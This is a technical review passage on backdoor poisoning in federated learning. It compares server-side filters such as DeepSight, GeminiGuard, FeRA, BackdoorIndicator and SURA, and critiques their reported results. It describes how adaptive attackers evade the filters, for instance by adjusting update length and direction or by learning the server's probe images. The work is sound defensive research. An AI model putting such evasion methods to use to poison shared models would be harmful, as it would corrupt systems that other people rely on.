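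The same tests included Spectral, a parameter filter that learns to reconstruct normal updates and flags any update it reconstructs poorly. On non-IID CIFAR-10, Spectral flagged 17% of honest clients and missed 12% of attackers. Both rates were 3% for the dissimilarity filter. Some of that gap arises because Spectral flags every client whose reconstruction error is above the average, which causes false alarms even when all clients are honest.

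In a second set of tests, the attackers poisoned every round. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the dissimilarity filter kept ASR at 1.8% on average as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%. Spectral did about as well with up to 20% of clients malicious, but its ASR was above 54% when 30% or 40% were malicious. On two simple image datasets, Spectral kept ASR below 0.3%, so reading outputs helped mainly on harder tasks and with many attackers.

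The most relevant result for combining checks comes from a smaller test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The attackers kept their updates close to the previous round's average honest update so that they would look normal on a distance check. The dissimilarity filter still found every attacker without flagging an honest client, on both IID and non-IID data. The paper suggests that constraining the parameters made the models' behaviour more unusual, but does not test this explanation separately.

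Several conditions in these experiments made detection easier. In the image tests, attackers trained for ten passes over their data and honest clients for five. All clients took part in every round, so the server always had the same group to compare. The repeated attacks on image data lasted about ten rounds, and none of the tests used an optimised trigger such as A3FL or IBA. The filter also assumes that the early rounds of training are free of attacks and uses them to set one of its limits.

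### BackdoorIndicator

The dissimilarity filter uses the models' outputs instead of their hidden activations, but it still flags clients that differ from the rest. BackdoorIndicator, which Li and Dai proposed in 2024, tests each model on its own. Before a round begins, the server trains the global model to give chosen labels to out-of-distribution images, which do not resemble the clients' data. Honest training tends to erase this learned response, but training on a backdoor tends to preserve it because it also teaches the model to assign a fixed class to inputs with an unusual pattern. The server flags any returned model that still gives the chosen labels too often.

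This design is attractive because the server does not have to know the trigger or the target class, and an honest client with rare data can pass without resembling the other clients. In BackFed, however, the filter rejected almost every client. The table gives Dao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients malicious.

| Attack | Malicious updates found | Precision | ASR with BackdoorIndicator | ASR with plain averaging |
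|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% | 58.2% |
| Split trigger | 100% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 37.8% |
| Rare natural images | 99.2% | 13.6% | 24.4% | 46.6% |
| A3FL | 93.5% | 12.9% | 17.2% | 96.9% |
| IBA | 99.3% | 13.5% | 100% | 100% |

BackdoorIndicator's high recall is misleading. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 14% to 15% of the updates were malicious, so a filter that rejected every update would have 100% recall and about 14% precision. BackdoorIndicator scored close to this on four of the five attacks. In rounds without an attacker, it flagged 99.1% of honest updates. Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 61.3% with BackdoorIndicator and 74.8% with plain averaging.

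The low ASR against A3FL is therefore weak evidence of detection. When a server rejects nearly every update, the global model hardly changes, and a backdoor that needs poisoned updates has little chance to form. With the fixed trigger, the filter's precision of 10.7% was below the malicious share, so it rejected honest updates at a higher rate than malicious ones. The figures imply that attackers sent at least 30% of the few updates that passed, which probably explains why ASR was higher than with no filter.

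The Multi-Krum experiment left open whether the 100% ASR came from the missed updates or from the optimised trigger. Against IBA, BackdoorIndicator let through only about two malicious updates, compared with about 55 for Multi-Krum, but ASR was still 100%. This suggests that most of IBA's success came from optimising the trigger against the current model. The evidence is imperfect because a malicious update that passes when all the others are rejected makes up the whole average for that round.

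On FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, BackdoorIndicator was much more selective. It found 24.0% to 42.7% of malicious updates, depending on the attack, with a precision of 19.5% to 29.5%. For the fixed trigger, it flagged 43% of malicious updates and about 11% of honest ones. Against IBA, it found 36.5% of malicious updates, while Multi-Krum found 0.2% and FLAME 1.3%. A recall of 36.5% is too low to stop an attack that repeats for hundreds of rounds, but it shows that a behaviour check can find updates that distance and angle checks almost entirely miss.

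Dao and colleagues do not explain why the filter behaved so differently on the two datasets. Honest CIFAR-10 clients, which had about 500 images each, may have trained too little to erase the planted labels, in which case their models would fail the filter's test along with the attackers'. A cut-off based on attack-free rounds might have prevented many of the false alarms and would allow a fairer evaluation of the method.

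### Backdoors that feature checks miss

A malicious client's activations can be about as similar to an honest client's as two honest clients' activations are to each other. Obioma and colleagues saw this in the CKA comparison described earlier, but they do not report average similarities, so it is unclear how common the problem is. They argue that filters such as FedAvgCKA are vulnerable to it because they rely on a single similarity measure, which an attacker can try to match.

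Even a good feature check misses some malicious updates, and their effects can build up. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this backdoor leakage. They trained a handwriting classifier for 12,000 rounds with 3% of clients malicious. The defences they compared included two versions of SPECTRE, a filter that estimates the normal spread of the data and looks for outliers. One version read gradients and the other internal representations. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% with every defence tested, although SPECTRE delayed this the longest.

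If a server samples ten clients per round and 3% of clients are malicious, it receives about 3,600 malicious updates in 12,000 rounds. A filter that misses 3% of them, as the dissimilarity filter did on non-IID CIFAR-10, lets through about 108. In the experiment by Lian and colleagues, 80 unfiltered updates over 200 rounds were enough for an ASR of 87%. The two cases are not equivalent, because over 12,000 rounds the missed updates would be much further apart and honest training would erase part of their effect in between. But a recall of 97% against single-round attacks does not show that a filter will keep a backdoor out over thousands of rounds.

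As a remedy, Wang and colleagues train a second model using only the clients that pass the filter, and stop before a backdoor has time to form. The server uses this model whenever the main one predicts the class that the attacker may be targeting. On the handwriting data, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 95% to 99%. The method depends on the model learning its main task faster than the backdoor. With 3% of clients malicious, main-task accuracy reached 99% while ASR was still no more than 1%, but with 25% malicious, the model learned the backdoor first.

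### Backdoors hidden in features but visible in parameters

Results from centralised training, in which one party trains the whole model, suggest that hiding a backdoor from one kind of analysis can leave it exposed to another. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 existing attacks against removal defences, some of which fine-tune the finished model while others prune suspicious neurons. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10 for three attacks that aim to make triggered and clean images look alike in the hidden layers.

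| Attack | No defence | After pruning, average of four methods | After fine-tuning, average of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDT | 90.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| DFST | 100% | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| Adap-blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% |

To see why the repairs worked, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In backdoored models, some neurons' outputs changed far more than any in a clean model, and deleting or weakening those neurons removed much of the backdoor. A defender could not use this measurement directly, because it requires knowing the trigger.

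The results behind these averages varied widely between methods. Most of the defences also ran the model on clean images, typically 1% to 5% of the training set, so they did not rely on parameters alone. The exception was CLP, a pruning method that uses only the weights. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR to 1.2% for SSDT and 3.5% for DFST but left Adap-blend at 99.6%. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, SSDT still had an ASR of 94% after CLP. Backdoors hidden in the features were therefore not reliably visible in the weights.

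These results may also not carry over to federated learning because the defences repaired one finished model, whereas a filter must decide which of several updates to reject, each produced by only a short period of local training. A backdoor in a federated model may also come from many small updates, none of which contains the strongly reacting neurons of the final model. Finally, pruning can remove a backdoor without identifying who planted it, so its success does not show that a parameter check would have caught the attacker.

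Feature comparisons also differ between the two settings. The centralised attacks hide the difference between triggered and clean images within one model. A federated feature check has no triggered images and compares different clients' models on clean ones. An attack could hide the difference within one model and still change the clean activations enough for the server to notice, or leave the clean activations almost untouched without hiding that difference. To find out which happens, researchers would have to run these attacks in a federation and apply parameter and feature checks to the same updates.

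## Experiments with filters that combine both checks

DeepSight, GeminiGuard and FeRA each combine parameter measures with measures of how the submitted models behave. All three did well in their designers' tests. To show that the second kind of check helped, a study would need four results for the same attack: no filter, the parameter check alone, the feature check alone, and both together. The published ablations of GeminiGuard and FeRA do not include all four, so most of the evidence for combining the checks is indirect.

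### What a second check can add

Suppose a parameter check and a feature check each catch 80% of malicious updates and flag 10% of honest ones. The benefit of using both depends on how the server combines them and on whether they misclassify the same updates.

| The server rejects an update that fails | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check, used alone | 80% | 10% |
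| Either check, if their errors are independent | 96% | 19% |
| Both checks, if their errors are independent | 64% | 1% |
| Either or both, if their errors are identical | 80% | 10% |

Rejecting updates that fail either check catches more attackers, partly because it rejects more clients overall. A server with only one check could also flag 19% of honest clients by lowering its cut-off. If honest and malicious scores are both bell-shaped with the same spread, that single check would then catch about 89% of attackers. The second check would therefore account for only about 7 of the 16 percentage points gained by combining the checks.

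Rejecting only updates that fail both checks protects honest clients with unusual data, but an attacker then has to pass just one check. FeRA's main filter follows this rule, while GeminiGuard works more like a filter that rejects updates failing either check. DeepSight first groups similar clients and then judges each group.

### DeepSight

In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) designed a filter for a server that has no data. They argue that heavy training on the backdoor leaves traces in the model, while light training has little effect once the server averages in the honest updates. The attacker could scale up a weak update, but clipping would undo that.

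Each round has five steps:

1. For each class $k$, the server adds up the absolute changes to the weights and bias of that class's output unit. Call this total $E_k$. A class that is common in a client's training data usually gets a larger total. The server then computes each class's share of the squared totals:

$$C_k = \frac{E_k^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

2. It counts the classes whose $C_k$ is above a set fraction of the client's largest value. The fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of classes, whichever is larger. A low count suggests that the client trained mostly on a few labels. The server marks a client as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median.
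3. It runs 20,000 random inputs through each submitted model and through the global model. For each class, it divides the submitted model's predicted probability by the global model's and averages the ratios. It does this three times with different random inputs.
4. It clusters the clients separately by these ratios, by their values of $C_k$ and by the cosine distances between their output-layer bias updates. It then merges the three results into one final clustering.
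5. It discards every cluster in which at least a third of the clients are suspicious, clips the remaining updates to the median length and averages them.

DeepSight is mostly a parameter filter, because model outputs make up only a third of the evidence it uses to group clients and play no part in marking a client as suspicious. It also doesn't use any hidden layer.

In the original tests on next-word prediction and detecting malicious network traffic, DeepSight removed every attacker without removing any honest clients, and ASR fell from 100% to zero. A further experiment tested the filter separately from the clipping. The attackers tried to hide between 1 and 13 kinds of malicious traffic at once, and the table gives ASR averaged over nine types of device.

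| Server rule | 1 kind | 2 kinds | 3 kinds | 4 kinds | 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filter only | 0.0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Filter and clipping | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

With 13 kinds, the filter alone barely lowered ASR, but adding it to clipping reduced ASR from 11.5% to 1.1%. A likely explanation is that the filter removed some of the attackers. The few that remain can still plant a backdoor by scaling up their updates, unless clipping limits each one. AlignIns also relied on clipping against attackers its filter missed.

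This experiment reports results with the filter alone, clipping alone, both, and neither, which is enough to separate the effect of the filter from that of clipping. It does not separate the effects of the parameter measures and the model outputs within the filter.

Rieger and colleagues also varied how much of each malicious client's data was poisoned. The filter missed 6 of 25 attackers when the share was 8% or 10%, and all 25 when it was 5%. ASR stayed at zero in both cases because clipping and averaging removed the weaker backdoors.

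### DeepSight in BackFed

Dao and colleagues obtained much worse results on CIFAR-10 and much better ones on FEMNIST. They published no ASR for DeepSight on FEMNIST.

| Attack | Attackers found, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Attackers found, FEMNIST | Precision, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 58.1% |
| Split trigger | 16.6% | 11.4% | 24.3% | 93.7% | 59.8% |
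| Rare natural images | 7.7% | 5.4% | 49.7% | 56.7% | 38.0% |
| A3FL | 2.7% | 1.3% | 96.9% | 93.7% | 56.5% |
| IBA | 1.2% | 1.2% | 100% | 31.4% | 7.8% |

For the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the published rates imply that DeepSight flagged about 26% of honest updates and 10.4% of malicious ones. Honest clients were therefore more likely to lose their influence, which may be why the attack success rate was higher than the 58.2% under plain averaging. On FEMNIST, DeepSight flagged only about 7% to 8% of honest updates in the fixed-trigger test, and it was the most accurate of the six detectors against every attack except IBA.

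The class-counting step could explain much of this difference. Suppose for simplicity that $E_k$ is proportional to the share of a client's training labels in class $k$. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so a class counts if its share is at least about 13% of the largest share. An honest writer who uses all 62 characters equally often has a count of 62. An attacker who relabels 20 of every 64 images, as in this benchmark, has about 32% of labels in the target class and about 1% in each other class, which gives a count of 1, far below the cut-off of 31.

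With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a class counts only if its share is at least about 32% of the largest. At α = 0.5, an honest client could plausibly have labels split 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% over six classes, which gives a count of 3. If an attacker has the same data and targets one of the two rarest classes, its shares become about 35%, 28%, 17%, 10%, 7% and 3%. Its count is also 3, so it does not look suspicious. When honest clients train on only a few labels each, a focus on one label no longer reveals the attacker.

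This explanation concerns a parameter measure. The results therefore don't show whether the model outputs helped on FEMNIST or failed on CIFAR-10.

### GeminiGuard

GeminiGuard, Lyu and colleagues' filter, checks parameters first and then activations. It clusters the submitted models by their weights, summed cosines and summed distances. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer models are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then discards any model that is too far from every cluster centre.

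This first stage removes isolated models. Colluding attackers with similar models can form their own cluster and stay close to its centre, so this stage may not remove them. It may instead remove an honest client with rare data.

The cosines probably contribute little to the clustering, because the server computes them between whole models instead of between updates. All the models in a round start from the same global weights $w$. If the updates are small and at right angles to $w$, then

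$$\cos(w+\Delta_i,\,w+\Delta_j) \approx 1-\frac{\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2}{2\|w\|^2}$$

For example, if $w$ has norm 100 and two updates of norm 1 are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the models is 0.9999, compared with 1 for identical updates. Such small differences hardly affect k-means unless the server rescales the cosines. The formula also means that a cosine between whole models mostly measures the distance between the updates.

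In the second stage, the server runs 50 probe samples through each remaining model and compares activations from several layers, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) described in the previous section. If $d_i$ is client $i$'s average distance from the other models, its weight in the average is

$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(\dfrac{1}{d_i T}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\dfrac{1}{d_j T}\right)}$$

where $T$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Suppose nine honest clients have an average distance of 0.5 and one attacker has an average distance of 1. With $T = 1$, the attacker's weight falls from 10% under plain averaging to about 4%. With $T = 0.25$ it falls to about 0.2%, but so would the weight of an honest client at the same distance.

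### Where FLAME and FLARE fail

Lyu and colleagues also tested FLAME, which compares parameters, and FLARE, which compares penultimate-layer activations. The server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. Twenty percent of clients were malicious, and they poisoned half of their data. The table shows ASR for the Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10 under six ways of dividing the data.

| How the clients' data differ | FLAME | FLARE | GeminiGuard |
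|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 7.30% | 10.70% | 0.00% |
| Dirichlet split | 15.65% | 34.30% | 0.25% |
| Each group of clients has a main label | 8.95% | 14.14% | 0.46% |
| Two classes per client | 52.08% | 8.06% | 0.25% |
| Different amounts of image noise | 9.44% | 9.89% | 0.21% |
| Different amounts of data | 22.77% | 17.26% | 0.46% |

Against Neurotoxin, FLAME did better with the Dirichlet split, and FLARE did much better when each client had only two classes. Part of this pattern extends to other attacks. With two classes per client, FLARE had a lower ASR than FLAME against all five attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. When each group of clients had a main label, FLAME had the lower ASR in all ten comparisons. FLARE's advantage with two classes did not carry over to text, where it had the lower ASR in three comparisons and FLAME in two.

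The two-class result makes sense for FLAME, which has to find a group of at least six similar models among the ten clients in a round. Ten classes can form 45 pairs, so most of those clients train on different labels. Lyu and colleagues do not explain why FLARE handles this split better.

These results are the best evidence that the two kinds of check can fail under different conditions. One limit is that FLAME and FLARE differ in more than what they measure. FLAME discards models, clips updates and adds noise, while FLARE changes the weights in the average. Some of the gap between their results could come from these steps.

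Second, ASR is measured over a whole run, so it doesn't show which updates a filter missed. A combined filter catches more attackers in a given round only if the feature check catches updates that the parameter check misses. Two filters can have different ASRs across data splits and still miss mostly the same updates within each split.

GeminiGuard's ASR is also lower than the different strengths of FLAME and FLARE alone would explain. Choosing the better of those two for each split would give an average ASR of about 11% in the table, while GeminiGuard averages about 0.3%. Other parts of its design, such as the extra layers or the way it sets weights, could account for the remaining gain. The way the experiment measures ASR could also contribute.

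### How FeRA works

Obioma and colleagues observed that malicious clients' activations changed more uniformly across the probe samples than honest clients' did, and they argue that a reliable backdoor restricts what the model can learn. Their filter, FeRA, therefore looks for unusually low variance.

The server computes six measures for each client. Here $D_i = H_i - H_{\text{global}}$ is the change in activations on the 64 probe samples.

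| Measure | How the server computes it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral score | Variance of the rows of $D_i$ along the direction where it is largest | Activations |
| Spatial score | Frobenius norm of $D_i$ | Activations |
| Combined score | 60% spectral score and 40% spatial score, after rescaling | Activations |
| Directional score | Cosine between the client's model and the global model | Parameters |
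| Mutual similarity | Highest cosine between the client's model and any other client's | Parameters |
| Spectral ratio | Spectral score divided by the median for the round | Activations |

The spectral score measures how much a change in activations varies across samples, while the spatial score measures its overall size. Suppose one unit's activation changes by 1, 3 and 2 on three probe samples. The spectral score, here the variance, is 1, and the spatial score, here the Frobenius norm, is about 3.7. If the activation instead changes by 2 on all three samples, the spectral score falls to 0, but the spatial score is still about 3.5.

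FeRA has two filters. The consistency filter flags a client only if its combined score and directional score are both in the lower half for the round and its mutual similarity is in the top 40%. The norm-inflation filter flags a client whose spectral ratio is more than six median absolute deviations above the median. The server multiplies a flagged client's update by 0.1.

The consistency filter needs evidence from both activations and parameters to exclude a client. An honest client with an unusually stable model will usually pass if its parameters look normal. An attacker can also escape by looking normal on any one of the filter's three measures.

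### FeRA's results

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 10 of 100 clients sampled per round and 10% of clients malicious. Against Neurotoxin, FeRA's ASR was 1.74% at α = 0.2, 1.35% at α = 0.5 and 1.93% at α = 0.7. These average 1.67%, which Obioma and colleagues give as FeRA's headline figure for non-IID data. In the same tests, ASR averaged 11.9% with FLAME, 43.7% with DeepSight and 91.7% with plain averaging. FeRA lowered main accuracy by 4.2 points at α = 0.2 but by less than one point at the other two settings.

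In a wider test with eight attacks, the average ASR was between 1.7% and 2.8% for α from 0.2 to 0.7, but rose to 7.6% at α = 0.1. Three attacks accounted for most of the increase, with ASRs of 12.8% for IBA, 15.7% for a patch trigger and 18.7% for a trigger blended into the whole image.

The ablation used α = 0.5 and two attacks. In the second, Anticipate, the attacker bases updates on how other clients are likely to change the model in later rounds.

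| Server rule | ASR, Neurotoxin | ASR, Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.24% | 93.74% |
| Consistency filter only | 1.74% | 95.53% |
| Both filters | 1.35% | 1.84% |

The consistency filter alone was enough against Neurotoxin but ineffective against Anticipate. Adding the norm-inflation filter stopped Anticipate almost completely.

However, the ablation does not compare a feature check with a parameter check. Obioma and colleagues list the spectral ratio among their parameter measures, but they calculate it only from the spectral score, which comes from activations. Dividing every client's score by the same median does not change which clients stand out, so the norm-inflation filter sets an upper limit on a quantity that the consistency filter already uses. The ablation shows that unusually high and unusually low variation in activations can both be signs of an attack.

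Another passage in the same paper describes the ratio as a property of the weights in the network's largest layer. If the code follows that description instead of the formula, the second filter does use parameters, and the ablation would need a different interpretation. Even then, the ablation would not separate parameter evidence from feature evidence, because the consistency filter already mixes them. The paper also reports no result for the norm-inflation filter alone, so the consistency filter may have contributed nothing against Anticipate.

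### How FeRA catches lone attackers

The parameter measures in FeRA's consistency filter are hard to reconcile with the reported detection rates. The filter checks for high mutual similarity because colluding attackers have similar goals. But with 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 clients sampled per round, about 41% of malicious updates arrive in a round with no other malicious update to resemble.

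Under the approximate formula for cosines between whole models, a low directional score means a long update, and high mutual similarity means that another update is nearby. A long update is usually far from the others unless another attacker has sent a similar one, so a lone attacker should rarely meet both conditions. Yet the published recall is 94%. Real updates may not fit this simple geometry, but collusion cannot explain how FeRA catches attackers that arrive alone.

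FeRA's false alarm rate also varied across three runs with the same thresholds. It flagged 16%, 26% and 36% of honest clients, while ASR ranged from 1.4% to 2.4%. Reducing flagged updates to a tenth instead of removing them presumably limited the harm to main accuracy, which stayed above 90% in all three runs.

The same lenient treatment lets some of the backdoor through. In a 100-round attack, the server receives about 100 malicious updates. At 94% recall, about 6 get through at full strength and 94 at a tenth of it, equivalent to about 15 full-strength updates in total. In the experiment by Lian and colleagues, about 20 unfiltered updates were enough for an ASR of 51.5%. The comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but it makes an ASR near 1.4% somewhat surprising.

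### The missing comparison

No published ablation of GeminiGuard or FeRA removes a whole family of signals. Lyu and colleagues varied the parameter measures used for clustering but always kept the activation stage. Against IBA on CIFAR-10, ASR was 0.7% to 1.6% with weights only, 0.9% to 3.0% with cosines only and 1.6% to 4.95% with distances only. The choice made little difference, perhaps because the activation stage filtered out most of the malicious updates. A run without the clustering stage would test that explanation.

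Obioma and colleagues varied the weights in the combined score and the thresholds of both filters, but every version still used activations and parameters together. ASR stayed between 0.79% and 0.88% when they changed the weights. Stricter conditions for flagging a client raised ASR to 3.16%, while looser ones lowered it to 0.63% but flagged 36% of honest clients.

Some other recent work also tests each part of a filter alone and then both together, but does not pair a parameter check with a feature check. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) combines a score for how unusual a client's current update is with a record of the client's past behaviour. With 70% of clients malicious, the full system's main accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of either part alone. This supports adding a client's history to a check on its current update, but the experiment did not test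 activations and measured main accuracy instead of ASR. The ablation in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, covered earlier, also found a large benefit from using two checks, but both were parameter checks.

A second defence, such as a feature check added to a parameter check, is worth adding only if it catches attacks that the first misses. Fenaux and colleagues examined combining Krum, meant to handle single attackers, with FoolsGold, which handles groups of attackers by giving less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. They conclude that the combination offers nothing beyond Krum alone. They also note that fine-tuning and fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons before fine-tuning, both work mainly against small updates, so combining them still leaves a weakness against large ones.

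### Whether more layers help

The two recent filters give opposite results on how many layers the server should read. As described earlier, FeRA's ASR rose to about 93% when it read three layers together instead of one. GeminiGuard's fell when it used more layers:

| Layers used by GeminiGuard | ASR, IID | ASR, Dirichlet split | ASR, two classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30% | 1.60% | 2.17% |
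| 2 | 1.10% | 1.20% | 1.58% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 0.73% | 0.80% |

The difference could come from what each filter measures. FeRA's main filter flags low variation. Suppose an attacker's activations have a variance of 1 at the penultimate layer and 10 at an early layer, while honest clients' activations have variances of 3 and 8. Both totals are 11, so the signal disappears when the server joins the layers. GeminiGuard measures distance from other clients. An unusual value in either direction increases that distance, so signals from several layers can add up.

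The experiments also used different attacks and networks, with FeRA tested against Neurotoxin on a ResNet-18 and GeminiGuard against IBA on the larger ResNet-50. GeminiGuard's improvements are also small, at most about 1.4 percentage points. Two of its other tables list ASRs of 0.98% and 0.10% for what appears to be the same IID experiment, so chance could account for part of the trend. Neither result supports a general rule about reading more layers.

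### ASR below the rate of ordinary mistakes

Some of GeminiGuard's ASRs are lower than a clean model's ordinary mistakes would lead one to expect. Suppose a model ignores the trigger completely. It will still sometimes choose the attacker's class by mistake. If the test has $K$ equally common classes and leaves out images that already belong to the target class, the average ASR over all possible target classes is

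$$\text{ASR}_0 = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{K-1}$$

Rieger and colleagues also note that ordinary errors can raise backdoor accuracy above zero without an attack. The table compares the rate expected from such errors with the range of GeminiGuard's attack success rate (ASR) across five attacks. The accuracies come from models that Lyu and colleagues trained without an attacker. Sentiment-140 is a set of short messages that the model labels positive or negative.

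| Dataset and split | Main accuracy | Expected ASR from ordinary errors | ASR with GeminiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet | 65.6% | 3.8% | 0.07–0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 63.2% | 4.1% | 0.18–0.59% |
| Sentiment-140, Dirichlet | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.50–0.96% |

A low figure for one attack would not be surprising. The model may rarely choose the target class, or the trigger may push inputs towards other classes. The test could also use images from a single class that the model seldom confuses with the target. Dao and colleagues found that the original work on Neurotoxin used such a one-to-one test.

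Those explanations are less convincing as an account of all five attacks at once, especially on Sentiment-140. That dataset has only two labels, so every misclassified message gets the other one. If only 1% of negative messages were classified as positive, about 53% of positive messages would have to be classified as negative for overall accuracy to be 73.1%.

The problem also affects FLAME. In the same experiments, its ASR on IID Sentiment-140 data was below 1% for all five attacks, although ordinary errors alone would give about 21%. This suggests that ASR was not calculated in the usual way, for instance because the clean model's errors were subtracted. If so, the comparison between filters could still be valid, but the absolute figures would not be comparable with those from other papers.

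FeRA's figures fit the expected rate better. With a patch trigger on IID CIFAR-10, its ASR was 1.26%, and ordinary errors alone would give about 1.3% at its main accuracy of 87.9%. On CIFAR-100, its ASR was 0.35%, and ordinary errors would give about 0.39%. FeRA may therefore have removed nearly all of the backdoor in these tests. However, Obioma and colleagues report an ASR of exactly 0.00% for every defence when there is no attack. Ordinary errors make that very unlikely, so the zeros may be placeholders rather than measurements.

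### Conflicting scores for older filters

A new filter looks better if the older ones in the same experiment perform badly. The table compares ASR for small fixed triggers on CIFAR-10 in two sets of experiments.

| Server rule | Obioma and colleagues, IID | Dao and colleagues, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.4% | 58.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 88.4% | 12.2% |
| FLAME | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 45.3% | 68.2% |
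| Robust learning rate | 2.2% | 11.3% |

The ranking of FLAME and Multi-Krum is reversed. Multi-Krum's 88.4% is surprising because the data were IID, which Multi-Krum handles best. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of attackers in each round, but this advantage cannot explain the whole gap, because Multi-Krum also kept ASR low without that information in the tests by Lian and colleagues.

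In the experiments by Obioma and colleagues, Multi-Krum's main accuracy fell from 87.1% without an attack to 76.3% with one, while accuracy under plain averaging hardly changed. Multi-Krum may have kept very few updates, or mostly malicious ones. If so, the result may reflect poor settings more than a weakness of the rule.

Training settings also affect how strong an attack is. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate made a fixed-trigger backdoor take hold faster and fade faster once the attack stopped. They set this rate to 0.1 for defences that use one, whereas Obioma and colleagues used 0.5. Results also depended on whether malicious clients shared the same training data, a factor that many papers leave out.

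Errors in the code can also affect results. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade filters, calculated DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting attackers. Obioma and colleagues describe DeepSight as clustering the covariance matrices of clients' representations, but the original method doesn't do this. If they implemented it that way, the 45.3% they report for DeepSight is the score of a different filter.

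## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever defence the server uses. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes updates to pass it. This attacker can also use any fixed attack, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong as the best fixed one. The attack success rate (ASR) in a fixed test is therefore only a lower limit on the ASR an adaptive attacker could achieve.

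### Why fixed attacks overstate a filter's strength

Multi-Metrics, a parameter filter, shows how large the difference can be. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, designed it because a single measure is easy to evade. The server measures how far each client's model is from the global model by Euclidean distance, by cosine similarity and by Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between parameters. For each measure, it totals the gaps between client $i$'s value and every other client's value. The three totals form a vector $x_i$, and the client's score is

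$$s_i = \sqrt{x_i^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x_i}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the totals across clients. This step, called whitening, puts the measures on one scale and allows for the fact that they tend to rise together. For example, take two measures whose totals have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A client with totals of 3 and 3 scores 3.1, while a client with totals of 3 and 1 scores 4.9 because that mismatch is unusual. The server averages only the clients with the lowest scores, which Fenaux and colleagues put at 30% of the total.

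Huang and colleagues reported that Multi-Metrics held the ASR to 3.06% against the fixed attack they considered hardest, which uses rare inputs and keeps updates short. When Fenaux and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew how it worked, four malicious clients out of 20 reached an ASR of 98.9%. The two experiments differ in more than the attacker's knowledge, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to adaptation. Multi-Metrics has also failed against fixed attacks. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured an average ASR of 94.5% over six such attacks on CIFAR-100 with very uneven data (α = 0.1).

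### What an adaptive test has to include

A defence that checks both parameters and features has to be tested against an attacker who tries to evade both checks at once. Changing an update so that it looks normal on one check may make it stand out on the other, so testing each check separately can give misleading results.

Kim and colleagues tested their own filter, SURA, which checks models' behaviour, against adaptive attackers. The server holds ten clean images. It trains each submitted model for a few steps to do worse on those images, then measures how much the model's error rises. Backdoored models tend to get worse faster than honest ones, so SURA rejects clients with an unusually large rise. The attacker could adjust an update's length, its direction or both, and in some tests also knew the ten images. The table gives ASR, with a dash where there is no published figure.

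| What the attacker adjusted | Images secret | Images known |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.37% | – |
| Direction only | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| Length and direction | 0.37% | 94.91% |

If the tests had let the attacker adjust only direction, SURA would have looked secure, even with the server's images disclosed. It failed only when the attacker knew the images and could adjust both properties. Keeping the images secret therefore protected SURA in this experiment. However, Fenaux and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker could evade MASA, an earlier filter of the same kind, without the server's own images.

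A convincing test of a filter that combines parameters and activations would use an attacker who knows both checks and keeps both signals close to normal at the same time. It would also report the ASR of the same attack without a defence. Hiding from a filter can weaken an attack so much that it would fail even on an undefended server, and a low ASR would then be little evidence that the filter works.

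### The Hammer and Anvil theory

Fenaux and colleagues explain why defences fail in terms of one number, the deviation δ. It is the distance between the average update that honest clients would be expected to send in a round and the average that malicious clients would be expected to send:

$$\delta = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}\big]\right\|$$

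The anvil defences, which include filters and robust averaging rules, work best when δ is large, because most clients are honest and a distant update is easy to recognise as an outlier. If the server limits each update's influence instead of rejecting any, the most distant updates lose the most influence.

Removal defences work best when the malicious change to the model is small, because a little fine-tuning can undo it. Undoing a large change may take so much fine-tuning that accuracy on the main task suffers.

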